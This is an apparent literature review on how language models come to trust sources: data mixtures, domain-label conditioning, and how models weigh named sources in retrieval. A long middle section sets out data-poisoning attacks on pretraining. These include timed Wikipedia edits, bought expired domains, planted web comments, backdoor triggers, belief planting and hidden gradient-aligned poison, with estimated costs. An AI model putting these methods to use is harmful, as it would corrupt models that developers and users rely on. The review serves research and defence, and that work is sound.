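Wikipedia is the usual example of a source that developers favour, and its share of some corpora is far larger than its size would suggest. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024) reports that Wikipedia makes up 4.5% of the text in SlimPajama, an earlier open corpus, the same share as all books combined. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia's share is about a hundredth of that, and the team did not repeat its text.

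Much of the difference comes from the size of the corpus. The model would have to train on all of Wikipedia about 72 times for it to make up 4.5% of Dolma 3's 5.93 trillion tokens, and the team's limit on repetition was roughly a tenth of that. The team also followed a rule that small, valuable sources have little effect in pretraining and are more useful later. The 0.04% figure understates Wikipedia's influence, though, because web crawls also contain Wikipedia pages.

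For midtraining, the team had a language model write reading-comprehension questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. These make up 3% of the midtraining text, or 3 billion tokens, which is more than Wikipedia itself contributed to pretraining. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers of an earlier model in the series similarly added academic and encyclopaedic material to the data for the later stage of training. Adding this material late may increase its effect on the model, because *Olmo 3* cites evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

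Some of this late weight goes to sources without a reputation for accuracy. Questions and answers that a language model wrote from Reddit discussions make up 5.9% of Olmo 3's midtraining text, almost twice the share of the Wikipedia questions. The team selected academically relevant forums, and the material raised scores on multiple-choice tests. Once rewritten, a claim from a Reddit comment looks like a quiz item, so Olmo 3 may have little evidence that it came from a forum.

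### Marking useful documents

Mixture weights control how often a model is trained on each source, but a document's text may not identify its source. *Metadata conditioning* adds a source label to each document, usually in front of the text.

Allen-Zhu and Li gave an early reason to think that labels could affect how much a model learns. One eighth of their training text was biographies of a limited number of invented people, and each fact about them appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths was "junk", biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared. The junk cut the amount the model stored about the first group 20-fold. When the researchers put the same marker in front of every biography in the first group, the reduction was only twofold. With the marker and 300 exposures, the model stored as much as it had from 100 exposures without junk.

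The marker had no meaning at the start of training, and no one told the model which documents were worth remembering. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that if developers put a domain name such as "wikipedia.org" in front of every document, a model would work out by itself which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

But the useful biographies were no truer than the junk, because the same procedure generated both. They differed in how often their facts recurred. When the junk consisted of biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no harm. The experiment shows that a model can use a label to concentrate on facts that recur in its training data. A label on a website that repeats the same falsehoods should help the model learn those falsehoods just as well.

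### Training with web domains

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo, places the web domain before each document during the first 90% of training, for example "en.wikipedia.org" before a Wikipedia article. The model uses the label to predict the document but doesn't have to predict the label. For the last 10% of training, the team removes the labels so that the model also works without them. Without this step, a model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3 on the team's ten tests when it received questions without labels, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

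With both stages, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used 33% less data. The method also helped models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and worked on three different web corpora. The 1.6-billion-parameter model improved by 5.2 points on elementary science questions but fell by 1.6 points on questions about social situations. The team trained each model only once because of the cost, but gives evidence that repeated runs would differ little.

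Gao and colleagues then tried other labels. The full page address did about as well as the domain, scoring 56.8. The last part of the domain alone, such as "org", scored only 56.2, presumably because it groups too many unrelated sites together. Labelling only the most common domains and marking the rest as "unknown" also reduced the benefit, so labels on small websites help too.

Replacing each domain with its own random string made no difference to the average. The model gained nothing overall from readable names like "wikipedia" and needed only labels that showed which documents belonged together. Random tags were also enough for implicit meta-learning in the experiments on aliases.

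The team suggests two explanations. The model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, in effect adjusting the mixture weights itself, as Allen-Zhu and Li proposed. Alternatively, the labels may help the model organise its knowledge without learning which groups are better. No test in the paper distinguishes between these explanations, but one result makes the second easier to believe. Labels describing a document's topic in two or three words, such as "gaming forum", scored 56.6, almost as well as source labels, even though a topic includes pages from both careful and careless websites.

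### Naming a domain when asking a question

A user can also put a domain in front of a question to a model trained this way. On a test of common sense, with no example questions in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7 without an address, 53.6 with the address of 4chan's message boards, and 60.9 with that of FactMonster, a trivia site. Naming Wikipedia made the model's text less toxic. The team also made up a suitable address for each test, such as one for a fictional quiz site. These raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7 to 57.2 but barely affected the ordinary model.

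The model has the same stored information in every case, and it receives no information about the question from either 4chan or FactMonster. It predicts how a page on the named site would continue. If it gives worse answers under 4chan's name, it has learned that text on 4chan is different, which is some evidence that it associates sources with kinds of content. This doesn't show how much it would trust a particular claim from 4chan.

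In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) give an extreme example of a label changing what a model states as fact. They label documents by topic and format, and exaggerate a label's effect by multiplying the difference it makes to the model's score for each possible next token. When they double the difference for the label of a personal blog about fashion and beauty, the model writes that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup".

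Models without labels have to infer the source from the text, which gives influence to whoever writes it. *Steerable by Design* (2026) illustrates this with a corpus drawn only from Wikipedia and Reddit. The model's prediction for the next token is an average over the two possible sources:

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

where f is the source. Suppose the model would continue with a correct date 95% of the time in Wikipedia text and 60% of the time in Reddit text. If it is 90% sure that it is reading Wikipedia, it gives the correct date a probability of 91.5%. If a few chatty sentences reduce that certainty to 20%, the probability falls to 67%. By the same logic, an author who imitates an encyclopaedia's style may get some of the treatment the model reserves for encyclopaedias.

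A label fixes f, so the style of the text no longer determines it. But a MeCo label is ordinary text, so anyone who can write the start of the input can write "en.wikipedia.org" there. *Steerable by Design* therefore passes its signal through a separate component that the text cannot alter.

### Later tests of the labels

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues compared several labels on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages selected for educational value. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the full web address in front of 90% of documents performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an unlabelled model did after 100 billion, but only when each test prompt included five example questions with answers. After 100 billion tokens, the labelled model averaged 47.8 with the examples and 46.9 without them, while the unlabelled model averaged 46.7 in both cases.

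Labels for quality or for topic and format gave no such benefit, and adding a quality score to the web address cancelled the gain. The team also failed to reproduce MeCo's improvement; its version scored 46.7, the same as ordinary training. The team mentions differences in the data, model and testing software as possible reasons. Both studies found that web addresses can speed up training, but their results differ on whether the MeCo recipe reliably does so.

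*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025) contradicted the finding that only addresses help. It used the same corpus and model size as the May study but added finer labels. The quality scores came from a program trained to imitate a language model's ratings of educational value from 0 to 5. The May study rounded these scores to whole numbers, which left only three levels because the corpus contains no pages below 3. The new study kept the first decimal, so a page might score 3.7 instead of 4. It also let a language model describe each document's topic and format freely, whereas the earlier labels had 576 fixed combinations.

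| Label before each document | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Domain only | 47.2 |
| Only the part after the domain | 46.9 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality, to one decimal | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, described freely | 47.3 |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

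With the finer quality scores, the model matched the unlabelled model's final result after 60 billion tokens, as it did with web addresses. The rounded and unrounded scores came from the same program and differed only in detail. Fine-grained quality labels can therefore help, and the earlier result applies only to coarse ones. This also explains why topic labels helped in the study by Gao and colleagues, where they were specific, but not in the May study.

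Combining the web address with the finer quality score sped up learning at first, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training. If the model learned something different from each label about which pages to rely on, the two together would probably do better than either alone.

Part of the benefit of a web address is unrelated to the source. The text after the domain often summarises the page, and the model can copy words from it when predicting the page's text. The size of this contribution is uncertain. In one result, the domain alone gave about half the improvement of the full address, but Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between the two.

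The position of the label matters too, as it did in the experiments with aliases and newspapers. Placing web addresses after the document, where the model had to predict them, raised the average only to 46.8.

The benefit from the five meaningless tokens is the hardest result to explain by trust in sources. The tokens carried no information about any document, yet they produced some of the improvement. The model's attention to them varied with the quality of the document, which suggests that it was using them to record something it had inferred from the text. Fan and colleagues say that they still don't clearly understand why metadata is effective.

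Developers have begun to use labels anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model whose developers put a readable line before each training document, giving its content type, language, domain and source. In news text, *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about an article's origin, and attributes most of it to the web address, which can reveal the country and the outlet. That study concerned questions whose correct answer depends on where the person asking lives. A model that answers such a question differently for Indian and British newspapers may be right both times, in which case its use of the label doesn't show which newspaper it trusts more.

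### Why better scores are not calibrated trust

These studies measure how much text a model needs and how many test questions it answers correctly. The questions cover subjects such as school science and common sense, and most have no source attached. A model that trusts an encyclopaedia and a rumour site equally could score higher after training with labels simply because it has organised its knowledge better.

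The test in the MeCo study that comes closest to measuring reliability is TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. MeCo scored 38.5 and the ordinary model 35.2. But the ordinary model reached 37.8 when trained on more data, as did a model trained on better-filtered data without labels. With at most 1,000 questions and a single training run, a three-point difference could partly be chance. Even a large improvement would not show which sources the model had learned to discount.

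To test calibration, researchers would need sources whose accuracy they know. They could train a model on pages from two domains, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%, then add new claims from each that appear nowhere else. For yes-or-no claims that started out at even odds, a calibrated model should end up about 95% confident in claims from the first domain and 60% in claims from the second. A model that was 90% confident in both would undertrust the better domain and greatly overtrust the worse one, but its average score on the usual tests might be just as high.

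## How poisoned training data exploits or creates trust

Developers filter, weight and label training data in ways that give some websites more influence than others, and an attacker can try to use that influence. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the data, and the developers train the model in their usual way. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from *model poisoning*, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure.

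Much of the research is about *backdoors*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a *trigger*, such as a rare string of letters, and then does what the attacker wants, for example by writing gibberish. Poisoned data can also plant a belief, which needs no trigger and affects everyone who asks about the subject. An attacker might also want to change how much a model trusts a source, but there is far less evidence on whether that works.

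### Speaking through a trusted source

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could place chosen content in datasets that developers used.

Many large image datasets contain only a web address and a caption for each image, for reasons of cost, privacy or copyright. Each developer has to download the images afresh, perhaps years after the list was published. By then some domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and change what they contain. In 2022, an attacker could have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets for $1,000. For two of the largest, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01%. Earlier work had found that 0.01% was sufficient for some attacks on image models, but it assumed that the attacker could also change the captions, which the buyer of a domain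 cannot do.

The buyer of a lapsed domain also gets what Carlini and colleagues call its "residual trust", because other people's systems keep treating the domain as they did under its previous owner. Web-domain labels in training data would probably have the same weakness. If a model has learned to rely on pages from a domain, their label will stay the same after the domain changes owners. The point about labels is an inference, since the study was mainly about whether poisoned content could get into a dataset.

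Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, so a false edit made at a random moment is unlikely to end up in training data. But developers usually work from periodic snapshots of the whole site, and the snapshot program went through the articles in a documented order. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article. A false edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even after a volunteer had undone it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

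Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers and Wikipedia, and proposed remedies. A maintainer who publishes a list of addresses can add a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, so that developers can reject altered files. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks, but the checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized image. For snapshots, the researchers suggested visiting articles in random order, or holding edits back until trusted editors have had time to reverse them. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

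Wikipedia's share of training data has also fallen. Zhang and colleagues calculated that it made up 4.3% of the corpus behind the first OLMo models, so an attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia could have controlled up to 0.27% of the training data. In Dolma 3, where Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply about 0.04% of the text, the same calculation gives about 0.003%. That is about a hundredth of the earlier share, but the corpus is so large that it still comes to more than 160 million tokens. The smaller share protects a model better if an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data than if they need a fixed number of tokens.

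### Planting content across many websites

An attacker can also spread content through comments on ordinary websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of this content would reach a training corpus. Instead of posting on real websites, they replaced comments in saved Common Crawl pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies together the chances of getting through each stage.

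| Stage | Share that gets through | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages, so the overall estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

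This lets us estimate how much effort a known attack would take. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor hardly depends on the size of the dataset. Graf and colleagues put that number at 250. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 random pages (250 / 0.00134), or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comments.

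Both figures are probably too low. In another sample of pages with comments, only about 23% accepted posts from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the number of random pages needed would rise to about 820,000. Some websites also block automated posts in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal. The estimate applies to one set of filters, and other developers use different ones.

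Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl would be more than all of Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%, so the comparison describes an upper limit rather than a forecast.

The filters barely distinguished poisoned comments from ordinary ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for the poisoned versions, a difference the team did not consider significant. In one test, a comment asserting that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter. Advertisements did not offer attackers a workable route. The team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in saved pages, because the browser fetches an advertisement only when someone opens the page.

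Another common cleaning step is to have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose, which removes some kinds of poison and leaves others. When Graf and colleagues tried this, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, the trigger for a backdoor in 6.7%, and plain claims that one company was better than another in 65.3%. Rewriting is a much better defence against backdoors than against false statements. It may even help a false statement by removing the casual style that would have marked it as a visitor's comment.

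Comments also make it unclear who wrote the text on a page. The cleaning steps evaluate each page as a whole and do not separate the article from the comments below it. If developers label the page with a newspaper's domain, the label also attributes strangers' comments to the newspaper. Graf and colleagues suggest extracting comments separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to see what visitors have added.

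### Changing what a model believes

The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments on backdoors. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant. There is good reason to doubt that this holds for beliefs. A trigger is usually a string that hardly occurs in clean text, so clean documents don't counteract the poisoned ones. But clean text usually contradicts a planted belief, and a corpus twice as large will contain roughly twice as many documents that, for example, give Paris as the capital of France.

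Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether poisoned training data can plant beliefs in a model. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poison consisted of conversations in which a chatbot always favoured one side of a comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 were factual, with the chatbot always giving the wrong answer. The team then fine-tuned the models, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. They measured the effect by checking which of two opposite answers to a new question the model assigned a higher probability.

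After both rounds of fine-tuning, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did, on both products and facts. One of the 7-billion-parameter models wrote that Texas was smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on general tests, so a developer relying on them would not have noticed the poisoning.

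If the team divided the 0.1% evenly among 100 comparisons in a single model, each comparison received about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the data. That is enough for far more than 250 short conversations. The paper also reports an attack that worked with 0.001% of the data in total, but that attack was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish. The team did not look for the smallest amount of data that would change a belief.

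Graf and colleagues did try smaller amounts of poison. They trained five models with poison that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, then fine-tuned them on clean data. Models of every size trained without poison chose the favoured company in 51% to 57% of tests, where 50% would mean no preference. The table shows how many percentage points poison added to that rate when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

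| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Before fine-tuning, model size made almost no difference. Fine-tuning then removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. The poison in these runs looked like a chatbot transcript, which a developer could easily filter out. The team also tested a version without speaker labels, which looked more like a real comment. Its effect before fine-tuning was nearly as strong, but the largest model retained none of it after fine-tuning (−0.3 points).

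This is hard to reconcile with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted beliefs persisted in models up to five times as large, with no clear pattern by size. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and amounts of training, and neither tested which difference matters. Graf and colleagues also tested only three pairs of companies, so gaps of two or three points could easily be noise. It's fair to conclude that poison in pretraining can leave a measurable preference in a finished chatbot, but not that it usually does.

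### Does the amount of poison matter, or its share?

The runs by Graf and colleagues also allow a rough test of whether beliefs follow the same rule as backdoors. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a given percentage the larger models saw more poison. Some runs therefore contained similar amounts of poison in very different amounts of clean text:

- The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference moved by 9.5 points before fine-tuning.

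- The 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% poison saw about 284,000, and moved by 11.1 points, although it had eleven times as much clean data.

- With 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens, the 150-million-parameter model moved by 16.0 points and the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2.

At a fixed share of 0.001%, by contrast, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The amount of poison therefore predicts the effect better than its share of the data does, though not perfectly. But these shifts were in preferences between companies, on which the clean data was close to neutral. Far more of the clean data supports a well-documented fact, and for such facts the share of poison may matter a great deal.

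The answer greatly affects how many pages someone planting comments must try. Suppose a 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens. If 270,000 poisoned tokens are enough whatever the size of the corpus, the attacker needs about 5,400 surviving comments, which means trying about 4 million pages at HALFLIFE's inclusion rate. If the attacker must poison 0.001% of the training text, Dolma 3 would require 59 million poisoned tokens and attempts on nearly 900 million pages. Even 4 million pages is more than twenty times the 186,000 needed for a backdoor, and that estimate doesn't account for what fine-tuning removes.

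A falsehood repeated often enough can also change what a model has already learned about an established fact. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 simple facts, such as the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit. Some statements gave the right answer (a puck) and others a plausible wrong one (a ball). The statements were written in several styles, including encyclopaedia entries, news reports and forum posts.

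When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. That rose to 27% to 33% when half the statements were false, and to over 55% when 90% or more were. The paper's abstract says that poisoning of 50% to 100% flips more than 55% of answers, which overstates the result at 50%. The share of unclear answers stayed about the same at every level, so the models were replacing one answer with another rather than becoming less certain. They often switched abruptly after a long period without change.

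Early in training, the models could also produce explanations that supported their new answers. For example, one model's explanation for a false atomic number was that helium has four protons. Later, its explanations broke down into repetition, but it still gave the false answer. When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but they more often gave an unclear answer than the false one.

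These results are weak evidence about web-scale pretraining, because the extra training data contained only the tested claims. A false statement could make up 10% of that data, a share no false statement would realistically reach in Dolma 3. The experiment is closer to a company updating a model on a narrow collection of documents, perhaps from a single data provider. It also doesn't show whether the models trusted some styles more than others, since true and false statements appeared in the same styles.

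### Creating or destroying trust in a source

In all these experiments, the poison contains the claim that the attacker wants the model to accept. An attacker who could change the model's trust in a source would not need to include the claim yet. The experiments on implicit meta-learning suggest how this might work:

1. Training can teach a model that documents with a certain marker, such as a publisher's name, tend to agree or disagree with the rest of its data.

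2. The model then learns more, or less, from later documents with that marker, even if nothing else in the data supports or contradicts them.

3. An attacker can influence how well a source's documents agree with the rest of the data.

4. The effect is strong enough in real training data to matter.

If all four premises are true, an attacker can make a model learn more from the attacker's own source or less from another source. None of the poisoning experiments described so far manipulated a source's record and then measured how much a model learned from that source's later claims, so this route is an inference from other findings, and it is no more certain than the least certain premise.

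**Learning the marker.** The experiments with aliases and with invented newspapers both support the first premise. In each, the model learned which sources agreed with the rest of its data without being told to. But the researchers had made the pattern much clearer than it is in web text.

**Learning from later documents.** The second premise rests on the experiment with aliases, where a tag changed how much the model learned from new definitions. That experiment is better evidence that trust can be destroyed than that it can be created. In the 2024 paper, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested new definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen, which provides a baseline. When asked who each alias was, the model did best on the definitions with the unfamiliar tag, less well on those with the reliable tag, and worst on those with the unreliable one. The team could not explain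 why the unfamiliar tag came first.

If this result carried over to websites, an attacker would gain nothing by building a site's reputation, because a new site would start with at least as much trust. But when the team trained the model on all the data in a single stage, it used definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the unfamiliar one. Ordinary pretraining resembles the single stage, since it mixes a source's older and newer documents. A later update on fresh web pages is closer to the two-stage version. An attacker's best strategy could therefore depend on how developers schedule their training, which outsiders may not know.

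An attacker can fill a website with accurate statements, but the site might earn no trust if it only repeats what thousands of others say, since the model can predict those statements without it. This is an inference from the small test where aliases stood for numbers, in which the tags had no influence once the model could work out the answers from the questions alone. To earn trust, the site would have to carry accurate information that other documents confirm but that the model has not already learned. An attacker could plant the confirming documents as well, but would then have to get two sets of documents through the filters.

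To discredit a good source, an attacker has to make its documents seem to contradict the rest of the corpus, either by forging documents in its name or by filling the corpus with documents that contradict it. Forgery is easiest if the model recognises the source by a name in the text, as in the experiment with invented newspapers, because anyone can write "According to" followed by a newspaper's name. It is harder if the marker is a web-domain label, which developers take from the page's address, though comments posted on the newspaper's own pages would still carry its label.

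Large sources should be harder to discredit than small ones. Suppose a newspaper has 10,000 documents in the corpus and 95% of them agree with the rest of the corpus. An attacker would need about 5,800 forgeries that all disagree to bring that down to 60%. For a local paper with 100 documents, 58 forgeries would be enough. This assumes that the model gives every document the same weight, which nobody has established, but the difference between large and small sources should hold under most assumptions.

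Removing the documents that confirm a source could have a similar effect, because they are evidence of its reliability. Fendley and colleagues note that almost all research on poisoning has examined inserting or replacing text rather than deleting it.

**Strength in real data.** The last premise is the least certain. The effect on definitions was small even in data designed to produce it. Pretraining data contains many other clues to a document's value, such as its style and subject, which may matter more than the publisher's name. However, the effect on definitions grew with model size.

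Fine-tuning might offer less protection here than it did against preferences between companies. Trust in a source would affect what the model learned from that source's later documents during pretraining. By the time fine-tuning began, the model would already hold the resulting beliefs, and fine-tuning would have to weaken them one by one. Results conflict on how well planted beliefs survive, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning would weaken these.

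Researchers could test this route at the scale that Zhang and colleagues used by adding articles from three invented publishers to a pretraining corpus. The first publisher's articles would agree with other documents, and the second's would contradict them. The third would appear only at the end of the corpus, where all three would make new claims about subjects that no other document covers. Poisoning could create trust if the model accepted the first publisher's new claims more often than the third's, and could destroy trust if it accepted the second's less often than the third's.

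### Poison that never states its message

Related evidence suggests that training documents can teach a model something none of them contains. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted to let a dataset's owner prove that somebody had trained a model on it. They chose a secret prompt and response, both meaningless strings of tokens, and taught models to connect the two without including the pair in the training data.

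Their method relies on gradient alignment, in which learning one text also improves the model's prediction of another. The team used an existing model to search for texts whose gradients resembled that of the secret pair, by maximising

cos(∇ error on the secret, ∇ error on the poison text)

Krasheninnikov and colleagues applied the same cosine measure to definitions and questions. In their experiment, ordinary training had aligned the gradients, whereas *Winter Soldier* chose the texts to align them.

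The team mixed these texts into the training data of new models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To detect the secret, it gave a model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's 20 most probable continuations. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, each would appear there by chance about once in 2,500 tries. When poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, the secret tokens appeared so often that the probability of a coincidence was below 10⁻⁵⁵. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests. Putting the secret prompt and response directly into the data worked even better, but they would have been easier to find.

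This is weaker evidence about trust than the shared mathematics might suggest. The models learned an arbitrary link between two strings, and a model can rank a string among its top 20 continuations without stating it as fact. Bouaziz and colleagues also assumed that the dataset's owner knows the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens, which an attacker may not know. A search procedure assembled the poison token by token, so rewriting the training data in ordinary prose would probably destroy it, as it destroyed the artificial strings that Graf and colleagues tested.

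However, the experiment shows that developers cannot be sure of catching poisoned data by searching for a claim they don't want the model to learn, because a model can learn a claim that no document states. Documents written to build up a source's reputation would be even harder to catch, since every statement in them could be true.

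## How models weigh named sources when documents conflict

Poisoned training data changes a model's weights before anyone asks it a question. A system that retrieves documents must also handle contradictions among the pages it receives when it answers a question. Trust is easier to measure during retrieval because researchers can change the name attached to a page and leave everything else the same.

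An early study of such contradictions, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), tested how features of the evidence, such as its relevance, affect a model's answer, but not whether it matters who the evidence comes from. The researchers gave models a controversial yes-or-no question and two paragraphs, one supporting each answer, and recorded which paragraph the model's answer agreed with. They ran each pair in both orders because order can itself affect the answer.

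### Measuring a preference

Schuster and colleagues tested how naming sources affects which of two conflicting values a model chooses. They used 13 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They took 373 invented people, buildings, products and other entities, and altered one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a hall's capacity. This gave them 7,440 pairs of tables that contradict each other on a single point. When the tables had no sources, the models chose the altered value about as often as the original, so neither version was more plausible.

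The sources were invented too. The government agencies had names like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", the newspapers followed common American patterns such as "The … Herald", and the individuals were either social media users or people with ordinary names. The model had to pick one of two answers, and the team read off the probability it gave to each. The measure of preference is the change in that probability once the tables have sources:

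source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose two tables give different birth dates for the same person. Without sources, a model gives a 60% probability to the date in table A and 40% to the date in table B. When the team attributes table A to a civil registry and table B to a social media user, the probability of table A's date rises to 75%, a source preference of 15 percentage points for the registry. With the tables in the opposite order, the probability of the registry's date might rise from 30% to 50%, a preference of 20 points. The average preference across the two orders is 17.5 points.

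Many models favour either the first table or the last. Subtracting the probability without sources removes most of this bias, but a model that already gives the first table a 98% probability has little room to move further. Models with stronger position biases showed weaker source preferences, so the team considers its estimates conservative. The measure also doesn't show which answer the model favours. In the reversed order of the example, the registry's name shifted the model's probability by 20 percentage points but left the model undecided.

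### Which sources win

Most of the 13 models ranked the four kinds of source similarly, and the models' rankings scored 0.74 on a scale of agreement from 0 to 1. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution (government agencies and newspapers) to both kinds of individual (named people and social media users). When Schuster and colleagues combined the rankings with a voting method, government agencies came first and newspapers second. No model had circular preferences, such as government over newspaper, newspaper over person and person over government. The combined ranking also held when the wording of the instruction and the labels on the answers were changed.

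A model can rank sources consistently even when the effects are small. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models, attributing one table to a government agency and the other to a social media user moved the answer by an average of only 3.4 points. When the second table was instead marked "No source available", the answer moved by 29.6 points. The explicit notice may account for some of that larger effect. When the team removed the notice and left the table without a source, almost all the models still preferred tables attributed to institutions, but naming an individual no longer had a consistent effect.

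Popularity mattered within each kind of source. All the models favoured newspapers with a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over those with 100 to 5,000, and social media accounts with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To check that the models weren't simply responding to large numbers, the team relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared.

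Demographic traits had weak effects. Most models slightly preferred women to men, older people to younger ones, people with academic titles to people without, and newspapers from the same place as the subject to newspapers from elsewhere. The preference for women is the reverse of what some studies of human readers have found.

Two equally plausible tables with no sources give no grounds for choosing, so the team ran a version with a third option, "Can't be answered". The models seldom chose it, and nine of the 13 gave it a probability of 20% or less. Naming the sources changed that probability only a little for most models, and 11 of the 13 still produced the same ranking.

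Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, used real names instead of invented ones. They gave 12 models pairs of articles or products with equivalent content but different labels, and asked which was better, for example which news story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences, which were mostly similar across models but varied by subject. When choosing papers for a seminar, models picked the one labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the subject was medicine and 19% if it was computer vision. This is sensible, since a source's reliability also varies by subject.

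The preferences were less sensible in other respects. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% of the time when it was identified by its X handle, @apfactcheck. If a model doesn't connect a handle with its owner, a false handle that looks more like the owner's name might be chosen more often than the real one. Some models favoured sources with more followers and others favoured those with fewer, whereas the models agreed when the sources were invented. But the tasks differed, since one had models choose the better-reported story and the other had them choose which of two facts to believe.

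### When repetition outweighs the source

Any preference for government agencies was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against social media users in three ways, and measured how much each changed the source preference compared with setting it against one table from one user.

| Support for the social media version | Average change in source preference (points) |
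|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 |
| One table that names both users | 6.17 |

All 13 models switched to the social media version whenever the table appeared twice. They kept to the government version when the table appeared once with two names above it. They were therefore responding mainly to how many times the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many people it was attributed to.

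Bayes' rule implies nearly the opposite. Only independent reports count, so a second user should have the same effect whether the claim is in one table or two. If the agency is right 90% of the time and each user 60%, the agency's version should have an 86% probability of being correct against one user and 80% against two. If each user is right 75% of the time, adding the second user should lower that probability from 75% to 50%. It can therefore be reasonable to side with a majority, depending on how reliable its members are, but not to side with a claim just because it is repeated.

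The effect also appeared when no social media user was named. Repeating a table marked as having no source reversed the earlier preference for tables with a source. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither version had a source, so naming a source did reduce the effect somewhat.

The team then told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better, but the team tried it on only one small model.

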